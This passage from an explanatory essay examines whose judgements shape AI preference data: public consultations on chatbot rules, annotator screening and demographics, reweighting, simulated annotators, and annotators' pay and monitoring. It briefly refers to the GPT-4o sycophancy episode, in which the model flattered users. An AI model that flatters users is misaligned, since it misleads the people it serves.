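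The participants discussed chatbot conversations that the researchers had chosen as borderline cases. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot told her that after five years in industry she no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant thought it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred her to someone who could. The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with the rules developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

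When the researchers sorted the rules by topic, 21% of the entries for the community's rules concerned impartiality, compared with none for Claude or Llama 2 and 4% for Sparrow. Only 11% concerned avoiding harm, compared with 30% to 73% for the developers' rules. The participants' interest in impartiality matches what Huang and colleagues found in the larger sample. The low figure for harm is harder to interpret, because Bergman and colleagues deliberately left out highly toxic examples, which gave participants less reason to propose rules against such content.

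Differences between the four groups were small in absolute terms. Five of the 21 entries from the Latino groups concerned impartiality, compared with three of 21 from the women's groups. With about a dozen people or fewer in each community, another set of participants could easily have reversed that difference. The team also did not train a model on the rules, so STELA shows what a consultation can add to a developer's list but not what a reward model would learn from it.

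### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained each ranking, without reading the Spec.

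OpenAI then asked an AI model to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Past annotators may therefore have affected this comparison between the Spec and the public's views.

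Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change reworded the rule on political content for broad audiences. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI declined to allow tailored political content and deferred a change on erotica for adults, although participants supported both. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that the accepted changes match what participants meant.

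In January 2026 OpenAI released *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same consultation. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and added their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The team published them in full, along with a shorter version containing up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. These crowd-written criteria therefore predict the group's overall preference much better than any one person's.

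The shorter version also shows how summarising can obscure disagreement. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The four criteria ask the assistant to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would see that affirmation as an opinion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants, which is why they kept the full set available.

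### The case for public input

The simplest argument for consulting the public is that AI systems affect many people who will never work as annotators. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Members of the public can also know things that developers don't. When a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers, a STELA participant objected that it had left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

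The other main argument is that people who dislike a rule may still accept it as legitimate if they had a fair chance to influence it. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* gives the example of Taiwan, where the government sent 200,000 text messages about AI-generated scams to random citizens and convened a representative group of 447 people. They deliberated in groups of ten and looked for ideas that people with different views could support. This is encouraging evidence about deliberation, but almost everyone opposes fraud, so agreement was easier to reach than it would be on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

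Turnout is a weakness of all these exercises. Matching a sample to the census by age and income does not make its members typical in other ways, such as their interest in AI or willingness to take a survey. Screening adds to the problem. STELA and OpenAI both required English, and Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, even though a tenant who has never heard of a language model may still receive an eviction letter written by one. Contracted annotators are no more representative, so these weaknesses are a reason to recruit better samples rather than rely on annotators.

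The developer's veto is a more serious problem. OpenAI had reasons for keeping one. Participants judged single conversations, and someone who sees no harm in one tailored political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million. But the company also has a commercial interest in many of the decisions it reviews, and participants had no way to appeal. A consultation on these terms is only advisory. It would confer more legitimacy if the developer said beforehand which questions the public would settle, and gave its reasons whenever it overruled the public.

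Some questions, such as the right dose of a drug, shouldn't be put to a public vote, however representative the voters are. The public has a much stronger claim to decide how cautious a medical answer should be, or whether it should mention cost. Developers can therefore ask the public to set standards and people with relevant training to judge whether an answer meets them. The GPT-4o episode suggests that experts also have a role in judging tone, since the expert testers sensed a problem that users had missed.

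Protecting minorities may require rights set out in a document that no vote can override, not just consultation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that collective constitutions amount to a kind of majority rule. The scoring used by Huang and colleagues guards against one opinion group overruling the other, but it offers little protection to a minority spread across both. If a religious community made up 5% of each group and unanimously opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and pass easily. Majorities can still be considerate, as the public's principle on disability shows. But consulting minorities may not produce these rights either. The participants in STELA all came from marginalised communities, and the researchers classed none of their rules as protecting human rights, compared with 11% of the entries for Claude's rules.

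*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that any single target will be too narrow, and that a model trained towards it may stereotype or exclude communities that the target does not represent. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose researchers worked on the public constitution, has since let separate communities write their own constitutions. In its *Community Models*, an AI model drafts an answer, checks it against the community's principles and revises it before the user sees it. A small group can therefore have a say without winning over a national majority. However, this does not retrain the model, so its drafts still reflect the preferences its developer trained into it.

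## Recruiting annotators and measuring the effect of their background

After deciding whose judgement should count, a developer has to find those people. The recruiters' choice of website, language, fee and entry test affects who ends up comparing the answers.

OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT had to pass a screening test that partly measured how often their choices matched the researchers'. Anthropic reported in 2022 that, for its first RLHF assistant, it had hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork and spot-checked their writing instead of filtering them by agreement with its researchers. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

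In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly hired experts such as doctors, lawyers and programmers in place of general crowdworkers. For example, xAI laid off about 500 generalist annotators in September 2025 and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Experts can catch errors that most crowdworkers would miss, but doctors and lawyers are also graduates, and Bourdieu would expect graduates to share certain tastes.

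### How a screening test selects for outlook

Screening for agreement removes careless applicants, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers. For example, a screening test might have 40 comparisons. In 20 of them, one answer contains a factual error, and every applicant picks the better answer 90% of the time. The other 20 depend on taste or values, such as how blunt an answer should be. Half of the applicants share the researchers' outlook and match them on 80% of these, while the rest match them on only 40%.

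Like-minded applicants will average 85% on the whole test and the others 65%, although both groups are equally good at spotting errors. With a pass mark of 75%, about 98% of the like-minded applicants will pass, compared with about 9% of the others, so more than 90% of those hired will share the researchers' outlook. The data will also look cleaner, because the chance that two people agree on a contested comparison rises from 52% among the applicants to about 64% among those hired.

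Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, point out that treating agreement as a measure of quality assumes each question has a true answer. They asked 262 Americans to rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments that an earlier project had already scored. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the earlier scores at 0.66, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. If a developer tested applicants against the earlier scores, White applicants would probably pass more easily. But part of this gap may be a statistical artefact. The sample matched the US population, so a typical comment had several White raters and few Black or Asian ones, and an average of few ratings is noisier.

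Even factual answer keys contain mistakes. Pei and Jurgens also gave annotators a standard reading-comprehension test and examined 50 questions on which their answers differed from the official ones. The annotators were right on eight of them. A developer can reduce both problems by screening annotators only on uncontested questions with carefully checked answers.

### PRISM: who is in the seat of power

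For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited a much wider pool of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants earned £9 an hour and spent an average of 70 minutes each, so their pay came to roughly £16,000 in total.

Two of the samples, from the UK and the US, were recruited to match census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific required at least 300 people per sample to guarantee a match, but the researchers still found some skew against recent census data. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national recruitments so that people from countries with many Prolific users wouldn't fill most of the places. Everyone had to speak English, and the full sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

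Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the participant's opening prompt in each conversation, each in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they applied their own standards. The project produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a participant's profile.

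In the survey, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and gave these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect their values. That item averaged 54, with scores spread widely on both sides.

In one of three case studies using the data, Kirk and colleagues examined whether people from different backgrounds raise different topics. They sorted the prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, religion and birthplace predicted each one. About 11% of the links were significant at the 1% level, roughly eleven times what chance would produce. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. The choice of annotators therefore affects which questions a dataset contains when annotators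 write their own prompts. Still, people from different backgrounds asked many of the same questions. One cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People who asked the same thing still rated the answers differently.

Another case study ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others. The ranking depended on who did the rating. Llama-7b fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa, and Palm-2 fell four in the United States. Subject matter also affected the ranking, as Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones. However, some of the regional shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, and the top ten models had fairly similar chances of coming out ahead.

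In the remaining case study, the most relevant to recruitment, Kirk and colleagues imagined letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a census-matched sample, or 100 people who were all male, all White or all aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole population and, separately, people who were not male, not White or under 45.

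Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the US data, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. More surprisingly, the choices of groups of 100 White people seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than those of representative groups, but they left non-White participants worse off. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White groups.

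No model satisfied everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when participants saw it in the opening turn with up to three others. That is well above the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers, but participants still preferred another model's answer more than half the time.

Kirk and colleagues chose among finished chat models and did not train a reward model. A reward model trained on one group's comparisons would also favour that group's preferred answers, so a similar effect is plausible. Its size would depend on the candidate answers and the training method.

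### Group differences in labels

To test whether annotators' background affects their labels, Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN, a collection of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. For one part of it, annotators each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). For the same comment, Black annotators gave ratings about 0.29 points higher on average than White annotators, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

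Background was also related to scores on the reading-comprehension test. People with graduate degrees scored about six points out of 100 higher than those with only a high-school education. Pei and Jurgens note that the gaps between groups mirror inequalities in education and economic opportunity in the United States. So for tasks with right answers, a developer may need to offer annotators training or more time as well as recruit more widely.

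The regression behind these results adjusts for the comment being rated but not for the individual annotator. It therefore treats 50 ratings from one unusually strict annotator much like ratings from 50 different people. This makes the differences look more certain than they are, especially for small groups.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. All 123 annotators, recruited in the United States, judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, so groups can't differ merely because they saw different conversations. The results are based on 104 of these annotators. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that race was the strongest demographic predictor of these ratings. But they called the demographic signal weak overall, and suggested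 that judgements of harm are too complex for a few traits to predict.

### Why background predicts individuals poorly

If groups differ in how they rate texts, a model given an annotator's group should predict her ratings better. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people, including ratings from POPQUORN and DICES. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open language model, the kind of prediction layer that reward models use and trained it to predict each annotator's rating of a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number, or both.

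For new texts judged by annotators in the training data, demographic details improved the model's predictions a little, and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID numbers did not improve the predictions further. For annotators who were not in the training data, the details hardly helped.

The researchers then found that the gains from demographic details came mainly from annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator is an Asian woman aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as reliably as an ID number. There was no consistent gain for profiles that many annotators shared. The model had learned how particular people rate, but almost nothing about how people of a certain age or race rate.

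*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of toxic comments, also found no significant improvement when a model had separate components for different demographic groups. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individuals' ratings. Take the gap of 0.29 points between Black and White annotators, and suppose for illustration that the groups are equally large and that ratings within each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Group membership would then explain only about 2% of the variation in ratings. If we picked one person at random from each group, the Black annotator would have the higher underlying rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. But with 1,000 people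 in each group, the difference between the averages would be more than six times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Pooling annotators' judgements cancels out many individual differences but not a small difference that a whole group shares, so the makeup of the pool can matter even when background predicts little about any one annotator. The same reasoning counts against token recruitment, because a developer who hires one Black annotator gets one person's judgement, not the view of a community.

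Xu and colleagues found demographics more informative. They built a model that sends each rating task to specialised sub-networks according to the annotator's traits. On a dataset of toxic comments with 17,172 annotators, it predicted ratings better than every competing model in every demographic group. It also did well on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, but worse on DICES, where the demographic signal was weakest. However, the model also used a learned code for each annotator, and in four of the five datasets at least 85% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data. These results show that demographic structure can help predict the ratings of annotators who are already in the training data, but they don't overturn the finding about annotators who aren't.

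In reviewing earlier work, Orlikowski and colleagues note that annotators' background seems to have the most effect when a text concerns their own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. A developer with a limited budget might therefore recruit carefully for such subjects instead of setting the same quotas for every task.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The researchers screened participants with attention checks, a minimum completion time and a search for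 people who gave every quality the same rating. These checks, which did not test whether participants agreed with the researchers, removed about a quarter of the recruits.

The abstract says that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, not a difference in scores. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, so if 30% of White participants gave a high rating, about 38% of Black participants would. The abstract also says that conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did, but the detailed results give 27.1% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity.

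For each pair of groups they compared, Ali and colleagues trained separate versions of seven language models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from both groups. Versions trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and versions trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

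This is direct evidence that the choice of annotators can change a trained model's behaviour, but not that it changes a reward model. Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. The groups were also small. The 138 Black participants could have supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality.

The result for emotional awareness is hard to interpret because Black participants gave higher ratings for this quality, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous raters may mark fewer answers as poor, so the model learns less about what to avoid. The scoring method may also have contributed. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers, and two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50. If its scoring was closer to White annotators'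 standards for emotional awareness, models trained on White annotators' ratings would have had an advantage.

In the same experiments, how the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more than who supplied them. Training on all the individual ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, while training on the majority's rating for each answer cut it by 0.158. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, cutting toxicity by 0.229. Using only answers on which everyone agreed cut it by 0.039, but participants disagreed on 85% of the answers, so this version had very little data left.

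Ali and colleagues also converted the five-point ratings into simpler scales. A three-point version cut toxicity by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so its smaller reduction may partly come from having less data.

### Reweighting a lopsided pool

A developer who can't recruit the right mix of people can give some annotators' choices more weight, as polling firms do. Suppose 80% of a pool belongs to group X and 20% to group Y, while the population is half and half. On one kind of question, 70% of X and 30% of Y prefer answer 1. The pool's overall support for answer 1 is

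0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

A reward model fitted to these choices gives answer 1 a lead of ln(62/38), or 0.49. In the population, support would be 50% and the lead 0. A language model trained on the unweighted data would therefore learn to favour an answer that the population doesn't prefer.

To correct this, the developer weights each annotator by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Members of X get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and members of Y get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its annotator's weight brings the fitted lead to 0.

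The correction makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on a few people. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 annotators, 800 from X and 200 from Y, this gives

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

Weighting makes the pool of 1,000 annotators about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones, which widens the margin of error by 25%. The effective sample shrinks quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. If only 20 of the 1,000 annotators came from Y, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample would fall to about 78. One careless person among those 20 could noticeably change the result.

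Reweighting can't represent people who are missing from the pool altogether. PRISM recruited only English speakers, so no weighting of its data can recover the judgements of people who speak only Bengali. Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who joined the pool resemble those who didn't. Suppose a screening test admitted mainly members of Y who think like the researchers, so that 60% of those admitted prefer answer 1, compared with 30% of Y as a whole. The weighted support for answer 1 would be 65% and its lead 0.62, still far from the true value of 0.

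Developers also can't weight by traits they haven't recorded. If people disagree mainly because of religion, balancing the pool by race and age may not help much. The answers annotators are shown also limit the preferences they can express. Work on the Community Alignment dataset found that language models' answers vary much less than people's preferences do, so annotators may never see an answer they would like. Even a correctly weighted lead of 0 can hide a split like the one over the religious parents.

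### Simulated annotators

Recruiting annotators from small groups is slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared such simulations with real people's ratings. They tested 23 open models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, using texts already rated by people of known age, gender, race and education. For each text, they measured how closely the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the ratings from the relevant group.

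When given no demographic profile, all the models came closest to college-educated annotators, and most came closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Occhipinti and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier study, in which GPT-4o and Claude were furthest from Black annotators.

For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use as judges, adding a demographic profile barely changed the average match with annotators. But it moved the models closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and women. The problem was worst for offensiveness, where asking a model to answer as a Black woman lowered its match with real Black women by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a perfect match).

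The following figures may explain why. They show how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for all annotators, and how much the profile changed the instruction-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
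| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models simulated them as much more easily offended. A developer who used these simulations to represent women would train a reward model on the stereotype that women are easily offended.

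Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a profile helped them no more than it helped small models. Profiles did help, on average, the versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so Occhipinti and colleagues identified instruction training as a likely reason the other versions did not benefit.

The study's largest model had 70 billion parameters, so stronger systems might do better. Each text had about six human ratings in total, so any one group's view of a single text is measured only roughly. The study also tested only ratings, not choices between two answers.

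Other researchers have found that profiles change how models annotate, but this does not show that the profiles make them accurate. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared demographic profiles with irrelevant details such as a house number or star sign, and found notable effects of gender, race and age. Xu and colleagues are more optimistic about using simulations to fill gaps in human data. They found that simulated ratings matched human ones moderately well, but the best way to mix the two depended on the dataset.

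Simulations can also produce opinions that no annotator holds. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) counted how often four small models gave a comment a label that none of its human annotators had chosen. When this happened, the larger of the four models were more confident than the smaller ones, so a developer can't rely on a model's confidence to detect these errors.

A developer who wants to use simulated annotators can first recruit a small number of real people from the group being simulated and have them judge some of the same answers. If giving the model a profile of the group makes its choices less like theirs, the developer should spend the money on recruiting more people.

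## How pay, supervision and monitoring affect the labels

Two annotators with the same background and opinions may choose differently if one earns a salary and can question her instructions, while the other earns a few cents per task and loses her account after too many mistakes. Most evidence on these conditions comes from interviews with and observations of people labelling photographs, road scenes and social media posts. Developers buy preference data through similar companies, so these studies suggest what could go wrong in preference labelling, but they don't measure those problems.

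### Who can question an instruction

AI developers often get their annotators through vendors. Some vendors employ annotators, train them and assign them managers. Others run platforms, which are websites where people pick up small tasks and software does most of the managing. A vendor with too few annotators may subcontract part of a large job.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, traced how annotators' questions about labels are passed up to clients. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two companies that label images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of similar companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin firm that buys labels. In Buenos Aires, an annotator who was unsure about a label asked a reviewer. If the reviewer couldn't settle the question, she asked the team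 leader, who could take it to a quality analyst and, if necessary, to the client, who had the final say. One reviewer remembered being certain of her interpretation until a client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

Platforms have fewer layers of supervision between annotators and clients, but annotators find it harder to raise problems. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and found that annotators generally had no way to tell a client that an instruction was wrong, although one platform let them comment on the outputs they were judging. One man said that annotators could be banned for asking a question in his platform's chat channel. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT could ask the researchers directly about difficult cases.

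Annotators sometimes gain a say in their working conditions by organising. At the Argentine company that Miceli and Posada studied, annotators had won permanent jobs with a fixed salary and were negotiating over home working and healthcare. Elsewhere, speaking up may be risky. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's AI answers, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions.

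### Guessing what the client wants

For one project, annotators at a company in Sofia labelled faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The client allowed seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Nearly all of the company's annotators were refugees from the Middle East, a region that had no label. The annotator who managed the project called the work easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. The company's founder said that when in doubt, they usually obeyed the client.

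Miceli and colleagues conclude that annotators mostly took clients' categories for granted, along with clients' right to impose them. Many of the annotators interviewed in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simplified answers, which weakens the evidence from those interviews. Some may have had objections they couldn't easily express.

A project in Buenos Aires is more relevant to preference data. A potential client asked the company to count vehicles at a petrol station and left the categories up to the annotators. The annotators weren't used to such freedom and worried about what the client expected. The quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

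Annotators often have the same kind of freedom when they label preference data, because an instruction to choose the better answer doesn't fully define "better". A paid annotator may try to guess which answer the developer would choose. If so, looser guidelines wouldn't necessarily make her labels reflect more of her own opinions.

Supervision has benefits too. Several annotators told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier. Consistency is also a reasonable goal when the task is to mark the dent on a car door. It becomes a problem when managers demand it on questions where people can reasonably differ. A machine learning engineer at a German company told Miceli and Posada that noise is "what doesn't fit your guidelines", a definition that counts honest disagreement as error.

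### Fear of losing work

Miceli and Posada conducted 55 interviews with annotators, managers and clients between 2019 and 2021 and analysed 210 instruction documents. Most of the tasks involved labelling images or text. A few resembled preference labelling, such as judging which of two lists of search suggestions was better.

The Venezuelan annotators earned about $20 a week on average, when the national minimum wage was, by their estimate, around $1 a month. One woman with diabetes paid for her insulin out of her platform earnings and said she couldn't risk losing the job. The platforms paid out only after an annotator had earned between $5 and $12, and anyone they banned before that lost the money. Everyone interviewed about platform work reported frequent bans from tasks. One instruction document included both an assurance that the client valued annotators' individual opinions and a warning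 that anyone giving "low quality responses" would be banned and not paid. An annotator with an unusual opinion couldn't know whether the client would value it or treat it as low quality.

The platforms' software checked annotators by repeating items to see whether they gave the same label, comparing their labels with known answers, and treating the most common answer as correct. In response, annotators wrote guides for one another, in Spanish, on how to avoid bans and stay close to the majority. One man who labelled hate speech said that clients wouldn't count a phrase like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though as a Latino he read it differently. Clients marked work that departed from their own standard as wrong. If he followed that standard, the dataset would record the client's opinion as his.

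Miceli and Posada recruited many of their interviewees through online groups for annotators, so people who share such guides are probably overrepresented. But even moderate conformity could affect a reward model. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, but half of the minority choose A because they expect the software to check them against the majority. A then gets 85% of the choices, and the fitted score gap between A and B rises from 0.85 to 1.73. The rate at which two annotators agree rises from 58% to about 75%. The data would look cleaner and the reward model would be more confident, although no annotator's opinion had changed.

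### Speed and shortcuts

For *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a research team spent five years studying people who do small online tasks in the United States and India. The team conducted surveys, experiments and more than 200 interviews, and covered four platforms, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed in 2026. The tasks ranged from flagging offensive pictures to captioning videos. The parts of the book on working conditions don't deal with preference data.

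The book describes an annotator in Hyderabad who compares two photographs of an Uber driver while a timer counts down. She isn't paid if the timer runs out or if the software rejects her answer, and she has no real way to complain about a rejection. In his Jotwell review of the book, the law professor Matt Bodie notes that annotators also spend much of their time, unpaid, looking for tasks and vetting the people who offer them.

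Piece rates reward speed. If a comparison pays $1, an annotator who spends six minutes checking both answers earns $10 an hour, while one who skims them in two minutes earns $30, as long as the skimming isn't caught. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a manager can bring it back by setting time limits. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that some people rating Google's AI answers through GlobalLogic had their time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15.

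The effect of hurried work on a reward model depends on which shortcuts annotators take. In the table below, annotators compare a short answer A with a longer answer B. The table shows the fitted score gap in favour of A when everyone reads carefully, when 30% of choices are coin flips, and when 30% of choices go to B just because it is longer.

| Share of careful readers who prefer A | Everyone careful | 30% flip a coin | 30% pick the longer answer |
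|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.32 |

Random choices shrink A's lead over B but don't eliminate it, so with enough data a reward model can still learn the right order. A shared shortcut is more harmful because it can reverse the order, as in the second row, where B comes out ahead even though most careful readers prefer A. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would only make the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

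Tired annotators may take shortcuts too. Annotators on piece rates lose money whenever they rest. According to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), annotators in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela have to keep foreign business hours and work in English. They plausibly rely more on length or formatting late in a shift, but interviews can't establish that. A developer could find out by giving some annotators a set of comparisons at the start of a shift and others the same set at the end.

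### Whose judgements arrive

Working conditions also affect who makes the judgements. Gray and Suri describe Kala, a 43-year-old in Bangalore whose job was to decide whether phrases contained adult content. She called in her teenage sons, who knew the slang better, and they decided together. Their help probably improved the label. But a developer who reweighted the data by age and gender would treat the sons' judgement as a middle-aged woman's.

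Open platforms also let people work as much or as little as they like, so a few annotators can do most of the work. Gray and Suri compare this pattern to the rule of thumb that 20% of people account for 80% of an activity. If 100 annotators produce 10,000 comparisons in that proportion, the 20 busiest supply 400 each and the other 80 supply 25 each. The effective sample is then about 31 equally active annotators. A developer can avoid this by capping the number of comparisons per person, though a cap would cut the income of those who depend on the work most.

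Not everyone on these platforms is desperate for money. Depending on the platform, between 29% and 54% of the people Gray and Suri surveyed said they worked mainly for self-improvement or independence, such as learning new skills or being their own boss. Fear of a ban probably affects these annotators less than it affected the woman in Venezuela who needed insulin. The same rules could therefore distort the poorest annotators' choices the most.

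### Handing the task to a chatbot

Annotators in a hurry can also have a chatbot do the task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, then used their keystrokes and a detector of AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up on another summarising task, Veselovsky and a larger team estimated that around 30% had done so. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use a model and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste.

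Those were writing tasks, and annotators might use chatbots more or less often when comparing answers. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so annotators have less typing to save, but they may still want to avoid reading two long answers. A click also leaves no text for a detector to examine. If many annotators let chatbots choose, the developer would be paying human prices for AI judgements and unknowingly training on AI feedback. Any bias the chatbots shared would appear to come from many independent people.

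### What an employer can learn from checks

A developer can't watch annotators think, so it has to infer their effort from the labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for preference data in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, the developer wants to know η, the probability that an annotator judges each comparison carefully rather than flipping a coin.

The usual method is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and count the matches. If the annotator's careful choices match the expert's a fraction *a* of the time, the overall match rate is

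η × a + (1 − η) × ½

This works well when *a* is close to 1, as it would be for questions with a right answer. On contested questions, a low match rate could mean that the annotator is careless or that she disagrees with the expert.

Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they make the same choice. Careful people occasionally change their minds, so suppose they repeat a choice 95% of the time. The repeat rate is then

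η × 0.95 + (1 − η) × ½

and *a* no longer matters. The table applies both methods to four annotators judging contested questions.

| Annotator | Matches the expert | Repeats her own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the expert's outlook (*a* = 0.8) | 80% | 95% |
| Careful half the time, shares the expert's outlook | 65% | 72.5% |
| Always flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Careful, has a different outlook (*a* = 0.2) | 20% | 95% |

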